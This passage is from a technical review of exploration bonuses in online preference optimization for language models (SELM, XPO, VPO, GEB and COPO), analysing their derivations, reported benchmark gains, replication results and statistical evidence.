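The bonuses in SELM and the XPO experiment both push the model away from its own latest output. SELM replaces its reference with the newest model every round, so this output is always the reference model's too. The XPO experiment keeps its reference fixed, so the two match only in the first round. Both bonuses also work against some winning responses. DPO makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, but XPO's bonus makes both less likely, and SELM's bonus makes a fresh response less likely even if it ranked first.

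This departure matters for the theory because VPO's derivation requires a calibration policy that doesn't depend on the algorithm's progress, and Xie and colleagues state their main guarantee for a fixed second sampler. In the version published at ICLR 2025, they describe a variant closer to practical pipelines. It draws the second response from a randomly chosen earlier model and applies the bonus to stored responses from all rounds. Their theory covers this kind of sampling, and the bonus needs no extra generation because it reuses stored responses, but they report no experiment with this variant.

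### How hard the bonus pushes

The tie-breaking argument assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The bonus is much weaker under gradient training, which takes small steps. Suppose a single adjustable score $z$ sets the good response's probability to $q = \sigma(z)$, and every sampled response so far has been the ordinary one. Each sample then contributes $\log(1-q)$ to the bonus term. The slope of this expression in $z$ is $-q$, so the push towards the good response is proportional to the probability it already has. At 8% the push is moderately weakened, but at one in 268,000 it almost vanishes. A language model shares parameters between responses, so updates on other responses may still make a rare one more likely. But the bonus itself helps least when the good response is rare and passive sampling is unlikely to find it.

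Zhang and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion, that the bonus moves training towards responses with high implicit reward. They base this on rewriting the bonus gradient as an average over the current model's responses, each weighted by $\exp(-h/\beta)$. But this weight equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. At the start of a SELM round, the model is identical to its reference, so every weight is one and the average gradient is exactly zero because probabilities sum to one. A sample of responses still produces some gradient, but without a consistent direction. Once DPO has changed the model, the largest weights fall on responses that have become less likely than under the reference. The bonus then mainly reinforces changes that the labels have already started.

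The weights in the experiments are also small. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss initially pushes each response in a pair with strength $\beta/2$, or 0.05. XPO's bonus pushes with strength 0.00001 in the first round, 5,000 times less. The two become equal only on pairs where the model already gives the winner a 99.99% chance of being preferred. For SELM's loss as derived above, the bonus starts out 500 times weaker than DPO on Zephyr and 5,000 times weaker on Llama-3. (The pseudocode leaves $\beta$ out of the bonus, which would make it stronger by a factor of $1/\beta$.)

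Small weights fit the theory, since XPO's theorem prescribes a weight proportional to $\beta$ that shrinks as the planned number of comparisons grows. A weak push can also accumulate over thousands of updates if its direction is consistent. Still, these ratios make it less obvious that a two-point difference between two trained models comes from the bonus.

Raising the weight too far could let the bonus outweigh the labels, because the log-likelihood of a response can fall without limit. For stability, Xie and colleagues clip the log ratio in the bonus term to between $-500$ and 500. Zhang and colleagues found that a large $\alpha$ made SELM "overly optimistic" and less effective.

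### What the experiments held equal

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zephyr had received only supervised training, so they first gave it one pass of ordinary DPO. Llama had already gone through preference training by its developer and went straight into the online rounds. They split UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs from single-turn conversations, into three equal parts, one for each round. PairRM, a small ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, supplied the labels.

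The plain and exploring arms shared the starting model, data, labeller, number of rounds and training settings. For the exploring arm, Zhang and colleagues also considered four bonus weights, from 0.0001 to 0.005. They chose one by average reward on held-out prompts, which at least avoids selecting it on AlpacaEval.

The XPO experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT, a model from the *RLHF Workflow* recipe that had only supervised fine-tuning. It used that recipe's prompts, about 20,000 per round, and its preference model as the oracle. XPO and the baseline each generated two responses per prompt for three rounds, using about 60,000 labels each. The baseline differed only in using $\alpha = 0$ throughout. Xie and colleagues scored every model themselves with the same evaluation settings.

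XPO's exploring arm also had $\alpha = 0$ in the third round. This is sensible because exploration helps through the next round's data, and there was no fourth round. It also makes the final comparison more informative, since any third-round advantage has to come from the earlier rounds' effects on the data or the model, not from a bonus in the last update.

### The lead appears late

The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with plain iterative DPO first in each cell and the version with exploration second. Zephyr's starting score was measured after its initial pass of ordinary DPO.

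| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 15.41 | 20.53 / 20.52 | 22.12 / 21.84 | 22.19 / 24.25 | +2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 30.89 / 31.09 | 33.91 / 33.53 | 33.17 / 34.67 | +1.50 |
| XPO, Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 9.08 | 23.27 / 22.14 | 23.68 / 24.65 | 27.33 / 29.35 | +2.02 |

Averaged over the three experiments, the exploring arm trailed by 0.3 points after the first round, led by 0.1 after the second and led by 1.9 after the third. Exploration should not help in round one, since both arms learn from responses by the same starting model. It can first help in round two, when the altered model generates the data. XPO fits this pattern fairly well. On Arena-Hard, it also trailed after the first round, by 18.7 to 19.2, then led by 23.2 to 20.1 after the second and by 27.2 to 24.9 after the third. SELM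 was slightly behind after two rounds on both models and took the lead only in the third.

This pattern could reflect a delayed benefit or just one lucky or unlucky round. Plain DPO barely moved in the third round on Zephyr and lost 0.74 points on Llama-3. Comparing the best checkpoint from each Llama-3 arm gives a difference of 0.76 points, half the reported gap. The bonus may well prevent plain DPO from stalling, which would be useful in itself. A fourth round could show whether the lead persists, but Zhang and colleagues chose three because too many rounds on the same amount of data made training unstable.

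Longer answers don't explain SELM's lead. On Zephyr, SELM's responses were slightly shorter on average than the plain arm's (1,694 against 1,717), and on Llama-3 they were about 1% longer. SELM's final MT-Bench scores were also higher, at 7.61 against 7.46 on Zephyr and 8.25 against 8.18 on Llama-3.

Xie and colleagues warn about variation between random seeds that is larger than any of the final AlpacaEval differences, but they report no repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues describe the SELM scores as "averaged with 3 runs", but they discuss the averaging only for MT-Bench and don't specify whether a run means a complete training run or a repeated evaluation of one model. Repeating the evaluation would reduce noise from the judge but not the variation between training runs.

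Three positive results out of three is some evidence that the bonus helps, but this would happen one time in eight if the bonus did nothing, and developers are less likely to publish a method that lost to its baseline. Even if the reported gains are accurate, the bonus accounts for a small part of the total improvement. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plain DPO achieved 87% of SELM's improvement over the starting model. In the XPO experiment, it achieved 90% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and 87% on Arena-Hard.

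Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim for Zephyr, that SELM beats iterative DPO in direct comparison even when DPO trains on twice the data. This would suggest that the bonus halves the number of labels needed only if DPO was still improving as data was added. Plain DPO gained only 0.07 points in its third round on Zephyr, so doubling its data may have added little. Measuring the savings would require plotting each method's score against the number of labels and comparing how many labels each needs to reach the same score.

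The ICLR 2025 version of the XPO paper doesn't answer the question either, because Xie and colleagues left out the experiments and describe its focus as "purely theoretical". They added a guarantee for large batches of pairs, which brings the theory closer to a three-round pipeline. The paper has no new training runs, so their figures all come from the single comparison in the first version.

### Mathematics and other academic tests

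The largest difference in the XPO experiment is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The exploring arm finished at 75.97% and plain DPO at 72.93%, a gap of about 40 problems out of 1,319. This gap could look like the effect the theory predicts, because correct solutions to hard problems are an obvious example of rare good responses.

The scores by round suggest another explanation. Plain DPO reached 77.79% after its first round, higher than XPO in any round, and then fell to 72.10%. XPO reached 76.57% and then slipped to 75.51%. In the later rounds, both models were losing some mathematical ability while training for chat rather than discovering better solutions, and XPO lost less than DPO.

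SELM doesn't reproduce the advantage. On Zephyr, GSM8K accuracy was 43.8% with the bonus and 43.2% without it, both below the model's 47.2% before the online rounds. On Llama-3, accuracy was 80.1% with and without the bonus.

Xie and colleagues tested nine academic benchmarks. XPO scored higher than plain DPO on the five in their main comparison and lower on the four in the appendix, which test science questions, truthfulness and commonsense reasoning. Its largest loss was on TruthfulQA, where it scored 59.74% and plain DPO scored 61.79%. Across all nine, XPO averages 59.61% and plain DPO 59.47%. This lead depends entirely on GSM8K, without which plain DPO averages 57.79% and XPO 57.57%.

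On six academic benchmarks, SELM averages 58.9% with Zephyr, compared with 58.4% without the bonus. With Llama-3, the averages are 65.0% and 64.8%. These differences favor the bonus but are very small. With Zephyr, both methods scored lower after the third round than after the second.

### Whether the bonus changes what the model tries

If exploration causes the gains, its effects should grow with the bonus weight and show up in the responses. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight, $\alpha$, on Zephyr. A value of 0.0001 gave results very similar to plain DPO, a large value worked poorly, and intermediate values did best. This pattern is consistent with a trade-off between exploration and learning from existing labels.

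The same ablation makes the Llama-3 result harder to interpret. The weight selected for Llama-3 was 0.0001, which had almost no effect on Zephyr. The models, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules differed, so the same weight could matter more on Llama-3. But if its effect is just as small there, the reported 1.5-point gain is mostly a difference between two nearly identical training procedures. Repeating both procedures with several seeds would separate these possibilities.

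Zhang and colleagues also generated responses to about 2,000 held-out prompts and scored them with PairRM. After two rounds, a larger $\alpha$ had shifted the scores upwards. However, PairRM is also the labeller used in training, and at the same stage SELM's win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses an independent judge, was still 0.28 points below plain DPO's.

After one round, SELM assigned higher implicit reward than DPO to both the chosen and the rejected responses in held-out data. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the optimism SELM is meant to produce. The responses in UltraFeedback came from various other models, so the result fits a shift of probability away from the model's own usual output, although the shift favored bad responses as well as good ones.

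They also sampled three responses per prompt from each arm after the second round and found higher implicit rewards for SELM on most prompts. If each model's implicit reward was computed on its own samples, the average reward is by definition $\beta$ times that model's KL divergence from the reference model. In that case, the higher rewards would mean that SELM had moved further from its reference, but not necessarily towards better responses.

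A more direct test would count the winning responses in later rounds that plain DPO's model would rarely have produced, then remove the pairs containing them from training to see whether the lead disappears. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues did this. They compared final models quite carefully but left the proposed cause largely untested.

### VPO and problems without rare responses

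Cen and colleagues evaluated online VPO for language models on TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts, and report that it outperformed the baselines. This result can show that the bonus helps outside chat, but the size of the gain isn't comparable with differences on AlpacaEval. Their other language-model experiment used offline VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It used fixed preference pairs and reversed the sign of the bonus, so it tests pessimism rather than exploration.

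Two small simulations of VPO show the bonus's effect more clearly because they average 50 independent runs. One has 10 actions with random rewards between 0 and 1, and the other has 50 actions whose rewards depend on a randomly drawn context. In both, the learner received five labels per iteration and used the reference model as the calibration policy. The baseline fitted rewards to the same kind of labels by maximum likelihood, with no bonus. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO had slightly higher total regret during the first 100 iterations but lower regret in the long run.

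Exploration usually lowers performance early and raises it later, but these problems contain no rare good responses to discover. In the 10-action problem, the random reference model gives every action a probability of at least 4%, so a batch of ten samples covers much of the set. The value of $\beta$ was 1 in that problem and 5 in the contextual one, far above the range in which Xie and colleagues prove that passive sampling fails. Cen and colleagues chose these settings to make the differences between methods easier to see.

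The advantage therefore probably did not come from finding responses that plain sampling would miss. The learner took only 20 small optimization steps per iteration, so its policy may have lagged behind the labels, and a term that pushes it away from the reference could have helped it catch up. Giving the baseline more steps per iteration would test this. If the advantage then shrank, the bonus would be partly correcting for slow optimization, and a similar effect could contribute to the gains of SELM and XPO.

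## A rerun of these bonuses, and a proof that their idealized form cancels

So far, the evidence for SELM, XPO and VPO comes from the people who developed them. Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) retrained all three with shared prompts and a shared preference oracle, and on average the three methods did no better than plain iterative DPO. Li and colleagues also prove that the idealized objective behind SELM and VPO has no effect on the trained policy under a KL penalty. However, the proof doesn't explain the rerun's results, because the losses these methods minimize in practice avoid the cancellation.

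### Why the idealized bonus has no effect

The idealized bonus is the highest achievable value of the KL-penalized objective, $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses. Adding a large enough positive constant to every reward for a prompt can make this bonus arbitrarily large without changing the Bradley-Terry fit or the optimal policy.

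Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and $\beta = 1$. Rewards of 0 and 1 yield a bonus of 0.62, and rewards of 0 and 2 yield 1.43. Adding 0.81 to both rewards in the first case raises its bonus to 1.43 without worsening the fit, so the bonus doesn't favor the wider gap.

Li and colleagues prove the general result by writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. Many reward functions lead to the same policy $\pi$, and the rewritten reward is the one equal to $\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. For this reward, $Z(x)$ is the average of $\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ over the reference model's responses, which equals the sum of all the probabilities in $\pi$, or 1. The bonus is therefore $\beta \log 1 = 0$ for every policy, and only the DPO loss remains.

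The same derivation gives worse results with other penalties. The forward KL divergence swaps the two distributions in the usual penalty. With it, the idealized bonus is SELM's term with the sign reversed, so it rewards the model for keeping the reference model's responses likely. For a wider family of penalties that includes the Hellinger distance, Li and colleagues show that the bonus is largest when the policy and the reference model are the same. But these results also depend on the convention used to fix the constant in the reward, because adding a constant to every reward raises the best achievable value under any of these penalties.

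### How the implemented losses avoid the cancellation

SELM and VPO both fix the additive constant in the reward, so shifting all the rewards no longer raises the bonus. With SELM's correction, which subtracts the reward of a reference response, the bonus in the example above becomes 0.12 for a gap of 1 and 0.43 for a gap of 2. These values are $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The implemented bonus thus rewards distance from the reference model in any direction, so the direction has to come from the labels.

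VPO's rewards should average zero under its calibration policy. Li and colleagues object that in practice VPO applies its term to rejected responses, whose rewards do not average zero. That part of the objection seems weak, because one can shift the rewards to average zero under any fixed distribution. A more serious problem is that the distribution of rejected responses changes with the model and the labels.

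XPO doesn't start from the idealized objective at all, so the lemma leaves its sample-complexity theorem intact.

Li and colleagues accept that the implemented losses can work and count all three as special cases of their own method. To test the lemma, they trained a version with the idealized bonus and none of these adaptations. With a KL penalty, its scores matched plain DPO's exactly, as they must if the two losses are the same. With the Hellinger and forward KL penalties, it scored 1.2 to 3.6 points below DPO in three of four comparisons and 0.6 points above it in the other. This mostly fits the prediction that the idealized bonus holds the model back.

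### The rerun

Li and colleagues ran each method for three rounds from each of two starting models: Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, and a Llama-3-8B model with only supervised fine-tuning, from the same *RLHF Workflow* recipe as the starting model in the XPO experiment. All methods used the same UltraFeedback prompts and took their labels from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. They then sampled 64 responses to each held-out prompt and measured how often the trained model beat the starting model. The table gives these win rates, with the difference from plain DPO in parentheses.

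| Method | Mistral | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 (−0.86) | 74.19 (+1.08) |
| XPO | 79.71 (+1.29) | 72.40 (−0.71) |
| VPO | 78.57 (+0.15) | 71.61 (−1.50) |

Each bonus raised the score on one model and lowered it on the other, and the six differences average about −0.1 points. On average reward, SELM and XPO were above DPO on both models and VPO was below it on both, but all of these differences were under 0.01. That is smaller than the standard deviation across Li and colleagues' repeated DPO runs, which was 0.02 on Mistral and 0.03 on Llama-3.

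They repeated plain DPO five times on each model but ran SELM, XPO and VPO only once. The standard deviation of DPO's win rate was 1.32 points on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama-3. If the bonus runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on Mistral and 1.2 on Llama-3. Only VPO's drop on Llama-3 is larger than that, and only slightly. The average effect of −0.1 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so a true average effect of 1.5 points in either direction would be compatible with these results.

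Run-to-run variation can be far greater. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports results for three seeds of plain online DPO, used to train models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters for harmlessness. The standard deviation of the win rate across the seeds ranged from 1.3 to 38.7 points over eight combinations of model and judge. The variation in the rerun is at the low end of this range.

The sign of the average effect also depends on the baseline. In both DPO arms, the single run in the table scored above the five-run average (77.49 on Mistral and 72.89 on Llama-3). Measured against those averages, the older bonuses are 0.5 points ahead. But every other method that Li and colleagues repeated also scored lower on average than in its single run, so this comparison probably favors SELM, XPO and VPO. The average effect is close to zero in both calculations.

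Li and colleagues were testing a rival method, so they had more reason to tune their own bonus than the older ones, and SELM, at least, is sensitive to the weight of its bonus. But they had no obvious reason to favor DPO over the older bonuses, since their method had to beat both.

The rerun also doesn't test the original gains of 1.5 to 2.1 points on AlpacaEval, the benchmark where they were measured. Li and colleagues evaluated DPO and their own method on it, but not SELM, XPO or VPO. A method could improve on AlpacaEval but not on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. Still, an improvement in general response quality should show up on both, and XPO fell behind DPO when it had nearly the same starting point as in its original experiment.

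### How the General Exploratory Bonus works

The method that Li and colleagues propose is the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). It lets the reward inside the idealized bonus depend on the reference model's probabilities, which offsets the pull of the penalty. With a KL penalty, the resulting loss reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GEB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \kappa\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u\big(\pi(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

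Here $\kappa$ is the bonus weight and $u$ can be any suitable function that decreases as the response becomes more likely. The experiments use $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\mathrm{arctanh}(1-\pi)$, up to constants. Choosing $-\log \pi$ gives the bonus in SELM and XPO. GEB needs no extra sampling and also works with the Hellinger and forward KL penalties, for which the derivations of the older bonuses fail.

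Li and colleagues define optimism by a derivative. As the reference model's probability of a response rises, the bonus must push the policy's probability of that response up less, or down more. They prove that GEB meets this condition, but unlike the theorem for XPO, their proof gives no bound on the number of labels.

The condition is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the reference model gives a common response a probability of 90% and a rare one 10%, and the model being trained starts with the same probabilities. The table shows the value of each bonus if the rare response's probability falls to 5%, stays at 10% or rises to 20%. Training favors higher values.

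| Bonus | Rare response at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEB with $-\pi$ | −0.86 | −0.82 | −0.74 |
| GEB with $\mathrm{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| SELM and XPO, $-\log \pi$ | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 2.95 | 2.00 | 1.63 |

All four bonuses satisfy the condition. Two of them favor the rare response from the start, and $-\log \pi$ favors neither direction at the reference model. The $1/\pi$ version initially favors making the rare response even rarer. Training on a finite sample reduces this problem, since the bonus doesn't push down a response that never appears in the sample.

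The formulas are harder to interpret for long responses. A 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about $10^{-31}$. Taken literally, $-\pi$ is then practically zero and $1/\pi$ is about $10^{31}$, so both need heavy rescaling. Li and colleagues note that the scale varies greatly between versions, and they choose $\kappa$ based on the ratio of the bonus to the rest of the loss.

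For such small probabilities, $\mathrm{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ is almost exactly $-\frac{1}{2}\log \pi$ plus a constant, which is SELM's bonus apart from its weight. In the experiments, the arctanh version scored 2.15 points above SELM on Mistral and 0.79 above it on Llama-3. Those differences must come mostly from the weight, the responses the bonus is applied to, or chance.

A small simulation shows GEB working as intended. It has 1,000 possible actions, each with its own adjustable parameter, and the starting policy rarely picks the best one. Over 5,000 iterations of 64 samples, plain DPO settled on an inferior action, whereas all three GEB versions found the best. The setting favors a bonus because 320,000 samples are enough to try every action hundreds of times. A language model has far too many possible responses to try each one.

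### GEB's results on chat prompts

The table compares plain DPO with the three GEB versions under a KL penalty. The five-run columns give means and standard deviations. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled (LC) win rates for the Llama-3 model.

| Method | Mistral, one run | Mistral, five runs | Llama-3, one run | Llama-3, five runs | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 78.42 | 77.49 ± 1.32 | 73.11 | 72.89 ± 0.86 | 25.72 |
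| GEB, $-\pi$ | 81.00 | 80.60 ± 0.96 | 74.34 | 73.90 ± 1.10 | 28.27 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 80.00 | 79.69 ± 1.10 | 74.76 | 74.36 ± 0.92 | 26.10 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.71 | 79.60 ± 1.01 | 74.98 | 74.55 ± 1.02 | 24.90 |

On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, GEB beat DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama-3. These results come from repeated runs, so they are better evidence than a single run. Li and colleagues tested 18 differences across both models and three penalties, and 13 had a p-value below 0.05. None passes a strict correction for 18 tests, which would require a p-value of about 0.0028; the smallest was 0.003, for the $-\pi$ version on Mistral. All 18 differences favor GEB, but they aren't independent, because each DPO arm is the baseline for three of them.

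The single-run comparison also favors the bonus methods because Li and colleagues tried five relative bonus weights, from 1 to $10^{-8}$, and used the best, while DPO has no bonus weight to select. If the weights made no difference and runs varied by about one point, picking the best of five would still add about 1.2 points on average. The repeated runs should remove this advantage if Li and colleagues settled on the weight before doing them.

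GEB's advantage over the older bonuses is less clear. SELM scored 74.19 on Llama-3, between 0.15 and 0.79 points below the GEB versions. On Mistral, XPO scored 79.71, the same as the arctanh version. These differences are too small to show that the new formulas are better, especially without repeated runs of SELM and XPO.

On AlpacaEval, the three GEB versions score between 0.82 points below DPO and 2.55 above it, with an average gain of 0.7. They rank in the reverse of their order on held-out prompts for the same model. Someone choosing a version by its score on those prompts would pick arctanh, the one that scored below DPO on AlpacaEval.

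Results with the other penalties suggest that some of this is noise. Under forward KL, the idealized bonus, which in theory should hold the model at its reference, raised the AlpacaEval score from 17.80 to 19.62. The arctanh version of GEB also scored 19.62. All the forward KL scores are well below that of plain DPO with an ordinary KL penalty, so a gain there has little practical value.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, DPO with a KL penalty solved 67.6% and the GEB versions solved 68.4% to 71.0%. The largest gain was 17 problems. Li and colleagues interpret the improvement as a smaller loss of reasoning ability during chat training, much like XPO's smaller decline on GSM8K.

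### How much of GEB's gain comes from exploration

The theory applies the bonus to responses drawn from the reference model, whichever response the labeller prefers. The main experiments apply it only to rejected responses, so that preferred ones keep gaining probability. DPO already lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one, and GEB lowers it further. This may improve the final model without helping it discover anything.

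Li and colleagues argue that the restriction preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it acts on, so if rejected responses were rare, the restricted bonus would discourage rare responses.

In their ablation on Mistral, restricting the bonus to rejected responses helped in all nine comparisons, though these are single runs. Averaged over three versions and three penalties, the bonus added 0.6 points over DPO when it acted on all responses and 1.8 points when it acted only on rejected ones. With the KL penalty alone, the gains were 1.2 and 1.8 points.

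Switching the bonus off in the final round, as Xie and colleagues did, would better isolate the effect of exploration. So would training plain DPO with a heavier penalty on rejected responses to see whether it matches DPO with the bonus.

Evidence about what the model samples is mixed. In the last iteration, responses from GEB models had lower probability under the reference model than responses from the DPO model. This follows directly from pushing the model away from its reference, so it confirms that the bonus has an effect but not that the new responses are better.

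Their diversity barely changed, as measured by distinct-$n$, the share of $n$-word sequences in a body of text that are unique. For two-word sequences, plain DPO scored 0.270 and the GEB versions 0.269 to 0.274. For four-word sequences, DPO scored 0.842 and the GEB versions 0.842 to 0.845. The $-\pi$ version was slightly less diverse than DPO on two- and three-word sequences, although it had the highest scores on Mistral and AlpacaEval. Distinct-$n$ can miss differences in meaning, since two responses can share most of their phrases and still reach different conclusions. GPT-4 rated the coherence of GEB's responses as comparable to that of DPO's.

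Performance stayed stable when the bonus was between one hundredth and one millionth the size of the main loss. It fell when the bonus was too large and returned to DPO's level when it was too small. The lower end is surprising because it is hard to see how a bonus a million times smaller than the loss could redirect a model's exploration, unless its small effects accumulate.

### Hard mathematics problems

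Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on math problems, where correct answers should be rarer than good responses to chat prompts. They sampled two answers to each of the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO-MATH-17K and kept only the problems where both were wrong. They then trained with plain DPO and the three GEB versions on those problems.

The table gives pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

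| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 |

GEB gained 5.0 to 6.3 points on AIME 2025, a high-school competition, and 6.8 to 8.0 points on OlympiadBench. These are the largest differences in the paper, and they appear where, in theory, a bonus should help most. AIME has only 30 problems, so the best gain there is about two problems. OlympiadBench is much larger, so its result is stronger evidence.

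The filter can select problems that the model sometimes solves. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 64% chance of passing the filter, and 16 samples for that problem would include a correct answer 97% of the time. The experiment therefore covers moderately hard problems as well as those on which passive sampling might fail completely. Filtering with more samples would make the test stricter.

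A model that tries several approaches can also score higher on pass@16 than one that repeats a single approach, even if its individual answers are no more accurate. GEB pushes the model away from its usual responses, so some of the gain may come from more varied attempts at test time and not from solutions found during training. Accuracy on a single attempt would help distinguish these explanations.

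The labels came from a verifier that checks the final answer, not from preferences. A verifier can distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, however unusual they are. A preference model may misjudge responses unlike those in its training data, and an exploration bonus produces more of those responses. The same bonus may therefore help less with preference labels than with a verifier.

The five repetitions cover the UltraFeedback results but not this experiment. All three GEB versions beat DPO by similar amounts, but they share one DPO baseline, so an unlucky DPO run would inflate all three differences. The comparison also left out SELM, XPO and VPO. SELM might well have performed similarly, since the arctanh version's bonus nearly matches SELM's on long answers.

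### Evidence from 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of SELM, XPO and VPO with several seeds. The closest work in 2026 again comes from teams with their own methods. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticizes bonuses like those in XPO and VPO for relying on averages over the current model's responses. These averages are hard to estimate from a limited history of comparisons, so the model may abandon a promising kind of response after a few unlucky labels. This explanation for weak results is separate from the cancellation lemma and, unlike the lemma, applies to implemented losses.

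Nan and colleagues keep a likelihood term like XPO's but reverse its sign. In their theoretical algorithm, the term stabilizes training by making the model's own recent responses more likely. Exploration is left to the separate explorer policy. They report consistent improvements with a practical variant on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These results support their combination of changes but can't show whether XPO's original term works.

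A useful replication would need more runs than most of these papers report. If win rates vary by 1.1 points between runs, detecting a true two-point gain with 80% probability takes about six runs per arm, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 20. Running SELM, XPO and VPO six times on each starting model would take 36 training runs, plus 12 for plain DPO.

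## Bonuses based on past comparisons and preference uncertainty: COPO, SE-POPO and DEPO

SELM, XPO and VPO push the model away from responses it already gives often. But how often the model gives a response is only a rough guide to how much the labels reveal about it, because a rarely sampled response can still resemble hundreds of labelled ones. COPO (count-based online preference optimization) and DEPO (data-dependent exploration for preference optimization) instead estimate how much past data reveal about a response. SE-POPO (self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimization) makes the learner optimistic about the probability of winning a comparison rather than about reward. The three papers report LC win rates 2.4 to 5.4 points above plain iterative DPO's, a larger margin than SELM's or XPO's. Only SE-POPO is clearly compared with a baseline that differs in nothing but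 the bonus, and its gain is about one point when the training oracle is the judge.

### Adding reward where past data say less

An upper confidence bound is an estimate plus a margin for error. A learner that ranks options by their upper bounds tries an option either because it looks good or because little is known about it. Each new label shrinks the margin, so an option that keeps losing soon drops out. For comparisons between two responses, the margin is usually an elliptical radius multiplied by a width $\gamma$:

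$$b(x,y,y') = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

Here $\psi$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, $\psi_s$ is that difference for past comparison $s$, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The matrix $V$ summarizes which kinds of difference the labels have already covered.

Suppose responses have two features, the amount of detail and whether they ask a clarifying question. In 99 past comparisons, the two responses differed only in detail, by one unit. In three others, they differed only in whether they asked a clarifying question. With $\lambda = 1$, $V$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

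| Difference between the responses | $\psi$ | Radius | Radius after one more such label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail only | (1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.0995 |
| Clarifying question only | (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| Both equally | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.361 | 0.339 |

If both estimated reward gaps are zero and $\gamma = 2$, the upper bound on the gap is 0.2 for detail and 1.0 for the question. An optimistic learner therefore acts as if the more detailed response wins 55% of the time and the one with the question wins 73%. One more label reduces the radius by 11% for the question but only 0.5% for detail.

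The radius depends on the difference between two responses, measured entirely by their features. Two bizarre but nearly identical responses have a radius close to zero, because comparing them would teach the learner almost nothing. If the features don't encode whether a calculation is correct, $V$ won't reflect that difference, however many correct and incorrect calculations are labeled.

### How COPO turns the radius into a count

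Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, start from an upper-confidence bonus of this type. If every combination of prompt and response has its own feature, the bonus for a single response reduces to $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has appeared in the data. COPO adds the average of this quantity to the DPO objective:

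$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{COPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

The original bonus averages the features and then measures the radius, while the count version measures each radius and then averages. Bai and colleagues treat the two calculations as equal, but they are equal only for one prompt with one possible response. Otherwise the count version is larger, so it is still optimistic, but more so than the original bonus.

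Real counts are useless for text, since a model almost never writes the same long response twice. COPO replaces them with pseudo-counts from a coin-flipping network:

1. Take the responses that the previous model generated and read off the language model's last hidden state for each one, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. Attach 20 random coin flips to each response, recorded as +1 or −1.
3. Train a small network to predict the flips from the hidden state, while the language model stays frozen.
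4. Average the squares of the network's 20 outputs. The result estimates $1/N$, and its square root is the bonus.

Coin flips are random, so the network's best prediction for a hidden state that occurs $m$ times is the average of the $m$ flips attached to it. The square of that average is $1/m$ in expectation. The bonus is the square root of this estimate, so it is about 1 for a state seen once, 0.5 for a state seen four times and 0.1 for a state seen 100 times. With 20 coins, the estimate of $1/m$ typically has an error of about 30%.

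For language, these counts must come from similarity between responses. The network has about 132,000 weights and is trained on some 400,000 coin flips per round, so it can't memorize them all, and responses with similar hidden states share a prediction, as they should with a pseudo-count. But a response unlike anything in the data has no training target, so its bonus depends on how the network extrapolates. If the output is close to zero, the method treats a new response as a very common one. Bai and colleagues plot the size of the bonus during training but don't check the counts against another measure of novelty.

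COPO's bonus has one clear advantage over SELM's, whose average gradient is zero at the start of a round. COPO's gradient weights each response by its own bonus, so even then it points, on average, towards responses with below-average counts.

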